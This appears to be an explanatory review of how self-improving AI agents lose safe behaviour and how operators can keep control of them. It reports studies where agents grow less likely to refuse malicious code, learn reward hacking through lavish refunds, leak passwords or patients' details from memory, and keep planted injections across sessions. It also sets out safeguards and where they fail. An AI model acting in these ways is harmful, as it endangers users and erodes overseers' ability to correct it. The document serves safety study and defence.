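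Sutton develops the case with Khurram Javed, his former student, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating the approximation. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", which puts them at odds with some of the self-training methods above. Sutton also says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" using the ideas behind the continual backpropagation algorithm. However, the best-known evidence for that algorithm concerns a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton and Javed have a stake in these claims because they founded a company to build continually learning agents.

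Abbas and colleagues, by contrast, argue that an assistant's needs arise on different timescales and that changing the weights should not be used to meet all of them. An assistant may need to remember a preference tomorrow, follow a new policy next week and keep abilities that its operator tested last month. A changing policy, for instance, belongs in a document that the assistant can look up and its operator can inspect.

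Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, counts changes to an agent's harness as continual learning. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the system must learn during use, over one uninterrupted lifetime, without being told where one task ends and the next begins. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents would not meet this standard because each attempt starts in a fresh environment. But none of these conditions requires the learning to happen in the weights. The argument that agents should learn from experience also leaves open where they should store what they learn.

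The experiments support using stored text for facts and preferences, which change often and which a user may want to correct. The case for training the weights is stronger for habits and skills, such as checking a query before submitting it or resisting a persuasive stranger. For the mail assistant, a stored note seems enough for the rule about early meetings. Training may be better used to teach it to notice when such a rule doesn't apply, as with the hospital appointment, though none of these studies tested that directly.

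## How safe behaviour erodes as agents learn

Models also learn in training to refuse to write malicious software, and later learning can weaken that habit. Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's own updates lead to unintended or harmful behaviour. This can happen without anyone attacking the agent or showing it bad examples. They found misevolution in all four parts of an agent that can change (the model, memory, tools and workflow). They used models from 2025 and earlier, some of them small, so their percentages don't describe today's products.

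### Four ways to lose caution

In a training method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from running the solutions. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, but every version that Shao and colleagues tested gave safe answers less often after training. They checked two of the models every 10 steps for 200 steps, and the decline was gradual.

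SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, concentrates its practice on steps it recently got wrong. After this practice, it behaved less safely in most risk categories of a benchmark for such agents. It followed the kind of harmful instructions it had refused before training, and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided. This loss of safe behaviour resembles the way neural networks forget old tasks.

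An agent with frozen weights can change in this way too. SE-Agent saves strategies from past coding work. In one test, it used the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds of ordinary software repair, then received 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 of them (99.4%) without the stored strategies and 87 (54.4%) with them. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 33, and the other 40 responses with the strategies were neither refusals nor successes. The comparison agent had no stored text at all, so the test can't show whether the strategies caused the drop in refusals or whether any long block of coding advice would have.

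Customer ratings can also teach an agent to behave unsafely. In a simulation of 100 rounds, a customer service agent behaved safely for the first 50. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. Such an agent may offer refunds that nobody requested, which pleases customers at its employer's expense. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, in which the agent learns to raise its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Similarly, if its owner thanked it for every booking, the mail assistant could begin to accept every invitation.

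To test this more widely, the researchers wrote 40 short histories of past actions and feedback in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Seven models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average when they could read these histories, and in none when they couldn't. One medical agent advised a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. The researchers designed the histories to make a shortcut look successful, so the result shows that models will follow a misleading record but doesn't show how often real records are misleading.

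Each of the 25 tests for tools had two steps. The agent first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the program it wrote. It then got a similar job that called for more care, such as unpacking an archive with a file path that could overwrite system files. Across eight models, the second job ended unsafely 65.5% of the time, either because the saved program had a flaw or because the agent used a sound program without the necessary checks. The researchers don't report how often an agent that wrote fresh code for the second job would have failed, so the tests don't show that reuse makes failure more likely. Agents were also poor at judging other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular public projects, the most careful of six models refused to turn it into a tool only 7.28% of the time.

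In the one case of workflow change tested, using AFlow to improve a coding workflow for the model Qwen2.5-72B reduced refusals of malicious requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. The resulting workflow looks harmless, since it only writes three solutions and picks one. But it tended to pick detailed answers, and working malicious code is more detailed than a refusal.

Part of this drop may come from making three attempts. Suppose each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step always picks a program over a refusal. The workflow then refuses only if all three attempts do, which happens 4.8% of the time (0.363³). The real attempts were probably less independent, because the test used a setting with little randomness. Still, the calculation shows how a workflow can become much less safe without any change to its model.

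### Newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory and tool experiments on 11 models, the newest from December 2025, in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. This risk report comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also took part in the original study. The table shows how often five of the models acted unsafely without and with a misleading history. Each percentage is based on only about ten cases.

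| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 60% | 0% → 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% → 90% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 20% |
| Grok 4 | 40% → 70% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 60% |

The effect was clearest in customer service, where ten of the 11 models were unsafe in 90% or 100% of cases with a history. In sales, the same ten were unsafe in at least 40% of cases even without a history, so memory explains only part of their results there.

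Claude Sonnet 4.5 never acted unsafely in these tests, which suggests that a misleading history does not always make an agent act unsafely. However, there were only 40 cases, so its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. It did much worse with tools, reusing a saved tool unsafely in 40% of tests and adopting malicious code from public projects in 86%. A warning in the prompt reduced the adoption of malicious code to 3% but did not change the rate of unsafe reuse. A similar warning hardly affected how often another model, Kimi K2, adopted malicious code (88% before, 87% after).

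For the tool results, Liu and colleagues counted a failure only when an agent reused a saved tool or adopted outside code. An agent that can do neither will always score zero, so the zero failure rates they report for all models before self-evolution are less informative than they look.

In one case from the same report, learning seems to have made agents safer. The researchers let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers gave one of the rewritten files to four models and tried 30 prompt injections on each. With the new file, 10 injections succeeded against Qwen3-32B instead of 16, and 4 against DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of 7. Against each of the other two models, one fewer succeeded. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 38 discussed safety or attacks, so the agents had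 in effect been reading security advice. This was a small test of one file, but it suggests that whether learning makes an agent safer or less safe depends on what it learns from.

### Is it the memory or the work?

In real use, an agent's work changes over the months along with its memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show how this can mislead an evaluator. They gave an email agent 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, dated January 2000 to August 2001. Unsafe replies accumulated over time, even for an agent with no memory. Enron was approaching collapse, and its emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. An evaluator who tracked only the agent with memory might have blamed its memory for unsafe replies that were partly due to the changing emails.

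To separate the two causes, the researchers changed only the agent's memory between tests. They rebuilt it as it stood after every 200 interactions, then gave each version of the agent the same 40 requests without letting it store anything new. They also gave the requests to an agent with no memory. The researchers attributed a failure to memory only if the agent with memory failed, the agent without memory did not, and the unsafe content matched something in the retrieved memory.

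In tests of eight memory designs, failures caused by memory generally became more common as the memory grew. The tests used simulated work at a medical practice and a university registrar's office, with about 4,000 interactions in each, and Enron mail. Designs that searched widely through old material reached failure rates of roughly 30–50% on the simulated work, whereas one that favoured recent messages often stayed between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron mail were lower. Shuffling the past interactions didn't remove the trend, so the memory's contents seem to matter more than the order in which they arrived.

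An agent can fail in this way even when each part of its memory works as designed. In an example from the paper, an office assistant at a medical practice stores notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication. The assistant finds the notes because they are about diabetes, and puts the first patient's details in its reply to the second.

However, the reported rates are too high. An AI model judged the replies, and when people checked a sample, they agreed with only 81 of the 161 failures blamed on memory. Some of the 40-request test sets were also weighted towards requests that had caused a failure in a pilot run. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors raise all the rates equally and so can't create an upward trend. This may not hold for one common error, in which the judge flagged replies that told people facts from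 their own records. A fuller memory contains more such facts, so the judge has more chances to make this error.

In a second experiment, the researchers put known passwords and keys in agents' files, so that a simple text search could detect any leak without a judge. They gave 20 software tasks to agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform called SecLaw. Before each task, they filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer work. Leaks became more common with a fuller memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, though the counts were small. GPT-5.4 leaked in at most two of the 20 tasks (10%) on OpenClaw and six (30%) on SecLaw. None of the agents ever pointed out the problem.

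### Two estimates from one benchmark

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested a personal assistant that could read an invented person's emails, appointments, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, the agent first did ordinary tasks and could change its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools and skills. The researchers then switched learning off and gave it safety tests. An agent that had learned nothing took the same tests for comparison. The experiment was run with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

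The results include two very different estimates of the harm from learning.

| Tests counted | Failures by evolved agents | Failures by unevolved agents |
|---|---|---|
| Selected tests, 720 for each | 316 (43.9%) | 0 (0%) |
| Every version tried, 3,435 for each | 1,105 (32.2%) | 833 (24.3%) |

The gap in the top row is large mainly because of how the researchers chose the tests. They wrote 12 candidate tests for each sequence and kept five that the unevolved agent had passed. They then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the evolved agent failed and the unevolved agent passed. An AI judge also had to trace the failure to something the evolved agent had stored.

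A search like this can create a gap even between identical agents. Suppose two copies of an agent each fail one test in four at random. If we keep only the tests that copy A passes, its failure rate becomes zero, while copy B's is still 25%. If we try six versions of each test, each version has about a 19% chance (0.25 × 0.75) of being one that B fails and A passes, so we would find at least one such version for about 71% of the tests. The real search was stricter because of the judge, and real failures are less random because some tests are harder than others. But the example shows that we can learn little about how safe the unevolved agents are from their failure rate of zero.

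The full results also include 242 versions, out of 3,435, that only the unevolved agent failed. A search in the opposite direction could have selected from these and made it look dangerous not to learn. Only the evolved agent failed another 514 versions, and both agents failed 591.

The selected tests show that ordinary learning can cause failures an agent would otherwise avoid, and that a determined search will find many examples. The bottom row is a better guide to the size of the effect. There, learning raised the failure rate by about eight percentage points, a relative increase of about a third. Even this comparison isn't neutral, because the rewriting targeted the evolved agent's weaknesses. Neither row measures how often an assistant would fail in everyday use, which would require a representative sample of real tasks.

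Meanwhile, the evolved agents completed 47.2% of the tasks in the selected tests, compared with 35.7% for the unevolved agents. An owner could therefore see an assistant become more useful without noticing that it was also becoming less careful. Changes to tools and skills led to failures in 55.8% of selected tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to standing instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. One agent produced a tool that hid private details only if the agent specifically requested it.

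### Why learning weakens caution

Shao and colleagues suggest three causes but did not test any of them in isolation. One is that safety training is shallow. Developers often add it late in a model's training, and further training may easily wear it away. This fits the results for changed weights, where practice on harmless coding problems reduced safety. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

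SE-Agent's safe behaviour eroded even though its weights never changed. In such cases, stored text may override the model's caution without removing it. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory-related risks, supports this explanation, because unsafe responses fell substantially when the researchers removed the accumulated memory.

Agents may also trust their own experience too much. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. A similar instruction reduced unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4% in cases with misleading histories. Misplaced trust therefore seems to be part of the problem, but many failures remained. In the newer tests, the instruction eliminated GPT-5.2's failures in sales but none of those in service.

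Al-Tawaha and colleagues, who ran the password experiment, think a long memory may also draw the model's attention away from its safety instructions, and that routine notes about configuration may make handling passwords seem normal. Their filler text was both long and about configuration, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

The remaining cause Shao and colleagues propose is that repeated learning strengthens an agent's focus on completing tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument about selection. An agent that stops to check or refuses a request will finish fewer tasks, so an update process that scores only finished tasks will tend to keep the versions that check less. For example, a mail assistant that asks before sending might score worse than one that just sends.

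*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) provides some evidence that safe behaviour can erode as agents learn. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills, with some malicious tasks among the ordinary ones. Learning improved performance on ordinary tasks in 15 combinations, but increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. A single successful attempt can teach an agent a useful procedure that includes an unsafe step. If success is the only test for saving a skill, the agent has no reason to remove that step.

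Saving an unsafe skill doesn't always lead to harm. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations and retrieved them in 19, but caused harm in a new session in only 15. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that the selection argument applies only when the score leaves safety out. An update process that penalised unsafe steps would favour different versions.

### Do small losses add up?

Lin and colleagues warn that many small losses can add up to a large one. If each update removes 1% of an agent's remaining safety, about 60% is left after 50 updates (0.99⁵⁰). An agent that once refused 99 out of 100 harmful requests would then refuse about 60.

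A test of each update could easily miss this decline. With 160 harmful requests, a loss of 1% means one or two fewer refusals, which could be due to chance. But after 20 updates, the total loss is about 18%, so a comparison with the original agent would probably reveal it.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that each update does the same damage, and the experiments give only limited support for this. Models trained with Absolute-Zero declined gradually, but the refund agent was stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed after one bad lesson. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents after every 20 steps of learning from harmless tasks. The success rate of attacks rose sharply early on and then levelled off, but safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. Lin and colleagues also expect some losses to be sudden, with little visible change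 until an agent passes a tipping point.

Early results are a poor basis for a forecast. SE-Agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% in three rounds, an average relative drop of about 18% per round. If this continued, the agent would refuse less than 2% of malicious requests after 20 rounds. The rate might instead level off at 50%, and three rounds are too few to show which will happen.

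The argument also assumes that nothing repairs the damage. Suppose each update still removes 1% of the remaining safety, but some correction then restores 5% of what is missing. If *s* is the share of the original safety that remains, losses and repairs balance when

0.01 × s = 0.05 × (1 − s)

which gives an *s* of about 83%. The agent would approach this level and stay there, however many updates followed. With repairs of only 1%, it would settle at 50%. The long-term result depends on how repairs compare with losses, so the 60% figure describes an agent that nobody corrects.

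Agents may not make these repairs by themselves. In the study that tested agents every 20 steps, none of the models returned to its initial level of safety. The people who run the agent would then have to make the repairs, for instance by checking updates and rejecting harmful changes, or by rolling the agent back to an earlier version.

### Planted memories

An attacker can exploit an agent's ability to learn. A fresh start normally clears a prompt injection. But Lin and colleagues point out that if the agent has saved something from the hostile text as a memory, skill or standing instruction, the effect can persist without further access by the attacker. The saved content may do nothing for weeks, until a task causes the agent to retrieve it.

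Saving a claim can also hide its source. Suppose the mail assistant reads a stranger's email saying that a supplier has new bank details, and records only "supplier's bank details have changed". When an invoice arrives a month later, the note looks like an established fact, and the owner may have no reason to connect the payment with the old email.

Inspecting each entry before the agent saves it can catch a direct command, but it may miss an entry that is harmful only in certain contexts. For example, a note about a diabetic patient's treatment belongs in that patient's record and does harm only when the assistant sends it to someone else.

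Entries that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, two legitimate emails state that one employee will receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. The agent summarises these as a range for European staff. When a third employee asks what to expect, it promises £20,000, which nobody has authorised. An attacker who could plant several innocent-looking entries might produce a similar result on purpose.

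An attacker may be able to mislead an agent without planting a false statement. In *MemEvoBench*, biased user feedback misled models, as did contaminated memories, and both problems persisted with a more realistic memory system. The refund agent's memory contains only a true record of a customer who got a refund and left a high rating, so a search for hostile instructions would find nothing wrong.

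## How to keep control of agents that start work and change themselves

Requiring approval for each action works only if someone is there to give it. An assistant that starts work at three in the morning must either wait for its owner or rely on permission it already has. Safety tests are also less useful when an agent learns, because the results describe only the version that was tested. They may not hold for an assistant that has since saved 40 notes and written two new tools.

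These problems need separate safeguards because limiting what an agent may do alone doesn't prevent it from learning a bad rule, and carefully checking its memory doesn't stop it from emailing the wrong person.

### Permissions for unrequested work

An owner who won't be present has to decide in advance what the assistant may do. A sensible approach is to sort tasks by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. Abbas and colleagues suggest separating drafting from authorisation, so that a support assistant can write an explanation of a refund but can't issue the refund without a separate check. The mail assistant could likewise draft replies and add private calendar entries without approval, but would need it to send a message or spend money.

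Horvitz's rule lets an agent take even a very harmful action if it is sure enough that its user wants it. Abbas and colleagues accept such trade-offs only for losses with a defensible price, such as wasted staff time. For severe harms, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, they set a limit:

pₖ ≤ εₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that a request leads to harm k, and εₖ is the highest probability people will tolerate. Useful work can't make up for exceeding this limit. The paper reports no experiments, and one owner's data can't verify a very low limit, just as it can't verify a very high threshold in Horvitz's rule. Removing the tool that could cause the harm is cruder but much easier to check.

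Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. *MemTX* (2026), which describes a system for repairing agent memory, gives each tool a fixed label as reversible or irreversible. The paper acknowledges that a fixed label doesn't work for a refund, which a company may be able to cancel only until the payment settles. Similarly, the mail assistant can withdraw an invitation after five minutes, but by the next day a colleague may have bought a train ticket to attend.

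The owner can also limit how far the assistant may go based on what prompted it to act. For example, the assistant might make a booking when the owner requests one, only suggest a booking in response to an incoming email, and only gather material during a scheduled review. A direct request is better evidence of what the owner wants than a stranger's message or the assistant's own guess.

Standing instructions can add limits such as "never move a client meeting", but a model may not follow them. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of agentic products, and eight raised the risk of agents violating their policies. One said that the "constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". The harness should therefore enforce the most important limits itself, for example by refusing any calendar change that involves a client.

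Enforcement can still fail if the harness loses track of who wrote what. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, describes cases in which automatic reviewers recognised an action as high-risk but approved it because the harness had presented an attacker's text as the user's own request.

One proposal in the survey sets a fixed limit on an agent's effects at the time the user grants it authority. The agent's permissions can shrink, but they can never grow past that limit, and nothing the agent writes can raise it. This would stop the mail assistant from treating its owner's past approvals as permission to stop asking. The proof assumes that every action passes through a monitor the agent can't tamper with. The paper doesn't test how often real permissions go out of date.

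Unattended agents also need a rule for when they can't tell whether an action worked. If an airline's site stops responding after the assistant submits a payment, trying again may buy a second ticket. Chen and colleagues describe a system, AID-Guard, that holds the original authorisation until it confirms that the first attempt had no effect, and only then allows another.

### Stopping the agent

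An agent can stop and ask when it needs a decision. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent trained to ask before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. It asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. The rate was 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

These results are from July 2025 and don't describe current models, but they help show the difference between a trained habit and an enforced rule. An agent that asks 99.9% of the time and sends five high-stakes messages a day would still send about two a year without asking. A harness that holds every outgoing message for approval doesn't depend on the model to ask, though it delays many harmless messages. It therefore seems best to have the harness enforce approval for payments and other actions it can easily recognise,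 and to rely on the model to identify when an ordinary-looking task needs a decision.

An agent that stops does not have to abandon the task. Abbas and colleagues list alternatives, including consulting another source, calling a more capable model and asking a person. At night, the mail assistant can still recheck the airline's site. If only its owner can settle the matter, it can leave them a question and move on to other work.

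People are less able to interrupt an agent when they aren't watching it. OpenAI's 2025 agent had a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites such as email and banking, which paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the conversation. This kept a person present but ruled out overnight work on those sites. Without such a rule, an off switch offers little protection while the owner is asleep, because the owner can't object the way the user did in the GPT-5.6 virtual-machine case.

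A delay can preserve some of this power. If the assistant holds its overnight messages until eight in the morning, its owner can cancel them before they go out. For messages that can't wait, a limit of three per night would at least reduce the possible damage.

### Saved versions and sources

To undo what an agent has learned, its operator needs a saved earlier version. That version has to include everything that can change, such as memory, skills, tools, workflows and any adapter, because restoring only the memory would leave in place any tool the agent wrote from it.

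*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a receipt before it accepts any change. The receipt records the agent's previous state, the proposed change, the test cases and the score. If monitoring later finds a violation, the system restores the previous state, records the failed update and repeats its checks before the agent resumes work.

Each memory also needs a record of where it came from. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, agents often drop timestamps and source links when they turn records into general rules. The stranger's claim about a supplier's bank details could lose its date and source this way.

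A source record is more useful if it also limits how the agent can use the memory. Chen and colleagues propose several levels of influence. An agent might be allowed to read an item as background, use it in a plan, copy it into a tool's input or treat it as authority to act. The agent could then ask the owner about the note on bank details, but never change a payment because of it.

One benchmark covered by the survey provides some evidence for this approach. Labelling each memory's authority reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0.0% across 350 pairs of cases, while success on authorised tasks hardly changed (39.7% before, 40.0% after). Stating the source in ordinary prose helped less. The test ended with the agent's action, so it doesn't show whether the labels would survive months of summarising.

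### Fast changes and slow changes

Abbas and colleagues would let an agent's external memory change quickly but make weight updates less frequent and subject to regression tests, which check that earlier abilities still work. Between the memory and the weights, policies would govern what the agent may store, who can retrieve it and when it expires.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* similarly suggests that agents test new lessons in external memory and put only repeatedly verified ones into their weights. If new evidence later contradicts knowledge in the weights, the agent should write that knowledge out as text to inspect and correct it.

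Neither paper tests this division experimentally. The division makes mistakes easier to reverse, but a change can still do harm before anyone reverses it, and stored text alone has made agents less likely to refuse harmful requests. A practical compromise would let a note about preferred meeting times take effect immediately, but hold any new tool or standing instruction until it passes a check.

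To find changes in behaviour, Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, asking for help or acting. D is the proportion of requests for which the next version chooses a different type. Suppose the mail assistant is tested on 200 saved requests, and after an update it acts without asking on six that it used to ask about. If nothing else changed, D is 3%, and a reviewer can go straight to those six.

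The measure misses changes within one type of outcome. If both versions reply to the accountant but the new one gives the wrong date, D doesn't change. Chen and colleagues recommend also comparing each version with a recorded baseline to catch slow declines.

### Checking an update before the agent keeps it

Most update checks test whether a change helps the agent finish its tasks. Duan and colleagues show why this can't be enough. In one of their small simulated worlds, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing some sushi. Four possible updates earn the same task reward of 50 in the same five steps, but two of them make the agent knock the sushi aside. A check based only on reward and steps can't tell those two from the others, whatever its threshold.

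DoppelVet therefore compares what the updates make the agent do:

1. It searches for an alternative update that gets exactly the same task results as the proposed one but behaves visibly differently.
2. It runs both from the same saved state.
3. A model reads both records and judges whether the proposed update is riskier. It does this twice, with the order reversed, because models can favour whichever record comes first.
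4. The system accepts the update, rejects it, or makes no decision and leaves the agent unchanged. It also makes no decision if it can't find a suitable alternative.

The researchers followed 464 starting programs through ten rounds of self-updating. They switched off monitoring and rollback so that only the checks could prevent harm. The table shows the percentage of starting programs with each outcome.

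| Check | Kept a harmful change | Safety fell at some point | Safety was lower at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task results only | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| One model reviews each update alone | 19.40% | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, a trained safety monitor | 25.22% | 18.32% | 7.97% |
| Four model critics review each update alone | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0.00% |

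With DoppelVet, only four of the 464 programs ever kept a harmful change, compared with 220 under the ordinary check. It also kept 89.58% of the safe updates, so it wasn't just rejecting nearly everything.

These worlds were much simpler than an inbox. Each had a limited set of possible programs, which made it practical to find alternatives with identical results. When the researchers tested written memories in simulated retail and airline conversations, policy violations fell only from 40 to 34 in 176 conversations (22.7% to 19.3%) with DoppelVet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

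The benefit of comparison also depends on which model judges. Duan and colleagues measured how often each judge would rate a random harmful update as riskier than a random safe one. In the simulated worlds, comparison raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.493, no better than guessing, to 0.925. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.994 without comparison and 0.996 with it, so reading the full record seems to be enough for a strong model in these worlds. Comparison helped strong models more on the customer service records, where GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 0.752 to 0.940.

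The trading experiments by Lin and colleagues give more reason for caution. Their agents tested proposed skill updates before choosing one, and the researchers then ran them on episodes the agents had not seen. The two sets of results agreed only 56.9% of the time under a loose acceptance rule and 55.8% under a stricter one. Guessing would agree half the time if an update were equally likely to help or not.

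The stricter rule halved harmful updates mainly by accepting far fewer updates of any kind. Of those it accepted, 29.5% improved results on the unseen episodes, compared with 9.3% under the looser rule.

DoppelVet checks whether an update causes avoidable harm in situations it can replay, while Lin and colleagues' agents had to predict how well an update would work in new market conditions. An assistant faces both problems. Suppose it tests the rule "no meetings before ten" on last month's requests, all of them routine. A better rule, "no routine meetings before ten", would produce the same behaviour on those requests, so the test could not show that it was better. The two rules would lead to different behaviour only on a non-routine request, such as the hospital offering an appointment at 8:40.

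Replay also needs a copy of the environment. The assistant can't test a rule by sending the accountant real invitations, so somebody has to build a simulated inbox and calendar. With ten alternatives and 20 test requests, testing one memory could take about 200 simulated runs, which may be reasonable for a new tool but not for a note about someone's favourite café.

Some checks consider more than the update itself. Chen and colleagues describe ChainGuard, which checks a new skill together with those already installed, because a skill that is harmless on its own can complete a harmful combination. Another method requires support from several sources before an agent turns repeated experience into a skill. In a small test, it blocked all 25 skills built from a single cluster of sources, but attackers who work together could make their records look independent.

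### Repairing what a bad memory has changed

Restoring an old version also removes everything good the agent has learned since. If the mail assistant saved the false bank details in March and its owner discovers them in September, a full rollback would discard six months of corrections. The owner could instead repair only what depended on the bad memory.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a way to find items affected by a faulty memory by following recorded links from that memory to whatever the agent produced from it. An item doesn't count as affected just because the agent created it later. The first search deliberately includes too many items, and a later step narrows them down.

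*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) withdraws all affected summaries and skills before rebuilding them, so the agent can't keep using them in the meantime. It then republishes only the replacements that pass validation. *MemTX* revokes beliefs, quarantines summaries until it can rebuild them, and tries to compensate for actions. It can only record irreversible actions, such as a payment to a false account.

Some affected items don't need rebuilding. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) compares several repair policies in a controlled test. One policy first rebuilds only the items derived directly from the corrected memory. It goes on to the items derived from a rebuilt item only if that item's content changed. Another policy keeps any item that still has at least one unaffected source. This second policy would work for the rule about early meetings if one of its three supporting notes turned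 out to be wrong. It would work poorly for a deleted door code, because a summary with ten other sources could still contain the code.

All these methods depend on a record of which items came from which. As the *MemTX* paper acknowledges, a repair can't follow a link that the agent never recorded. Changes to weights are even harder to repair. An operator can restore an earlier adapter, but no comparable record shows which weights hold the effect of one bad email.

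Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether repairs reach everything derived from a bad memory. An attacker needs only one route to succeed, whereas a repair has to cover every place from which the memory could return. Blocking a false payment, deleting the false note and correcting everything derived from it are separate tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

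Researchers have also barely tested what happens when learning resumes after a repair. If the owner deletes the rule against early meetings but keeps moving bookings on school mornings, the assistant may write the same rule again within a month. The repair would pass a test run immediately after the deletion, so an evaluator would need to let the assistant learn for several more weeks and then offer it another hospital appointment.

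### Safeguards for the mail assistant

The table applies these safeguards to the mail-and-calendar assistant.

| Property | Possible failure | Safeguard | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactivity | It rebooks a flight its owner had decided to skip | It can only prepare a draft overnight | The best seats may be gone by morning |
| Proactivity | A stranger's email prompts it to send out a bank statement | Work started by an email can't send attachments | It may still reveal private details in a reply |
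| Autonomy | It buys a nonrefundable ticket without asking | The harness holds every payment for approval | The owner may approve without reading |
| Autonomy | It buys two tickets after a site stops responding | It can't retry until it confirms that the first attempt failed | Some sites give no clear answer |
| Learning in memory | It saves a stranger's claim about bank details as fact | A source label prevents the note from changing payments | A later summary may lose the label |
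| Learning in memory | It applies a school-day rule to a hospital appointment | It tests the rule on unusual requests and keeps the original notes | The tests may include no similar case |
| Learning in tools | Its new scheduling program bypasses approval | It can't edit its own permissions | The owner may grant the program too much access |
| Learning in weights | Training makes it careless with other people's messages | The provider tests each version and keeps the old one | Tests find only the problems they cover |

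These safeguards work only if the agent can't rewrite them. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the enforcement credentials, audit records and recovery records where the agent has no write access. The agent can still read its rules, and probably should, since it needs to know when to stop and ask.

### What developers do

Lee and colleagues asked each developer to choose one risk that their team had tried to reduce, then list its causes, its consequences and the controls they used. Fifteen of the 35 limited how freely the agent could adapt, for example by fixing its sequence of steps or the format of its answers. Fourteen added checks on its actions, eight restricted its tools or surroundings, seven required human approval or review, five gave it easier goals, and three set time limits.

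"Adaptability" here means how an agent responds to an unfamiliar situation, so these interviews don't show how many teams restrict lasting learning. The counts also cover only what people mentioned about one risk at one company. The researchers chose developers who already had experience with such risks, so developers elsewhere may do less.

Most of these controls make a product less like an agent. One developer replaced keyword matching with an agent that wrote its own search queries, but found its results harder to repeat and later gave it a predefined workflow. Another said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Twelve developers described a trade-off between safety and performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering effort of building and maintaining controls.

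Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because these also relied on language models. The same concern applies to DoppelVet, whose judge is a model. This is a good reason to use ordinary code for simple rules, such as holding every payment above £50, which code can apply without interpreting anything.

Responsibility was unclear too. Fifteen developers said they had limited ownership of risks in components that other teams had built or that they considered outside their own role. One team's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's developers did not consider a priority, so the team had to look for a workaround.

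## What the law requires of systems that keep changing

Product safety law usually requires manufacturers to show that a product's design meets legal requirements before they sell it, and the approval covers that design. This works better for a kettle, whose design stays the same after sale, than for an agent that may have stored 200 rules of its own within six months.

Regulators can't reassess an agent every time it saves a rule, but if they allowed every change, the first assessment would mean little. The European Union and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have adopted similar compromises, in which the developer describes future changes at the start and has them assessed along with the product.

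### How the EU AI Act treats learning

The AI Act is binding law and places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and some medical devices. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the definition also covers systems that never change. It treats autonomy and learning as separate properties, but includes nothing about what starts a system's work.

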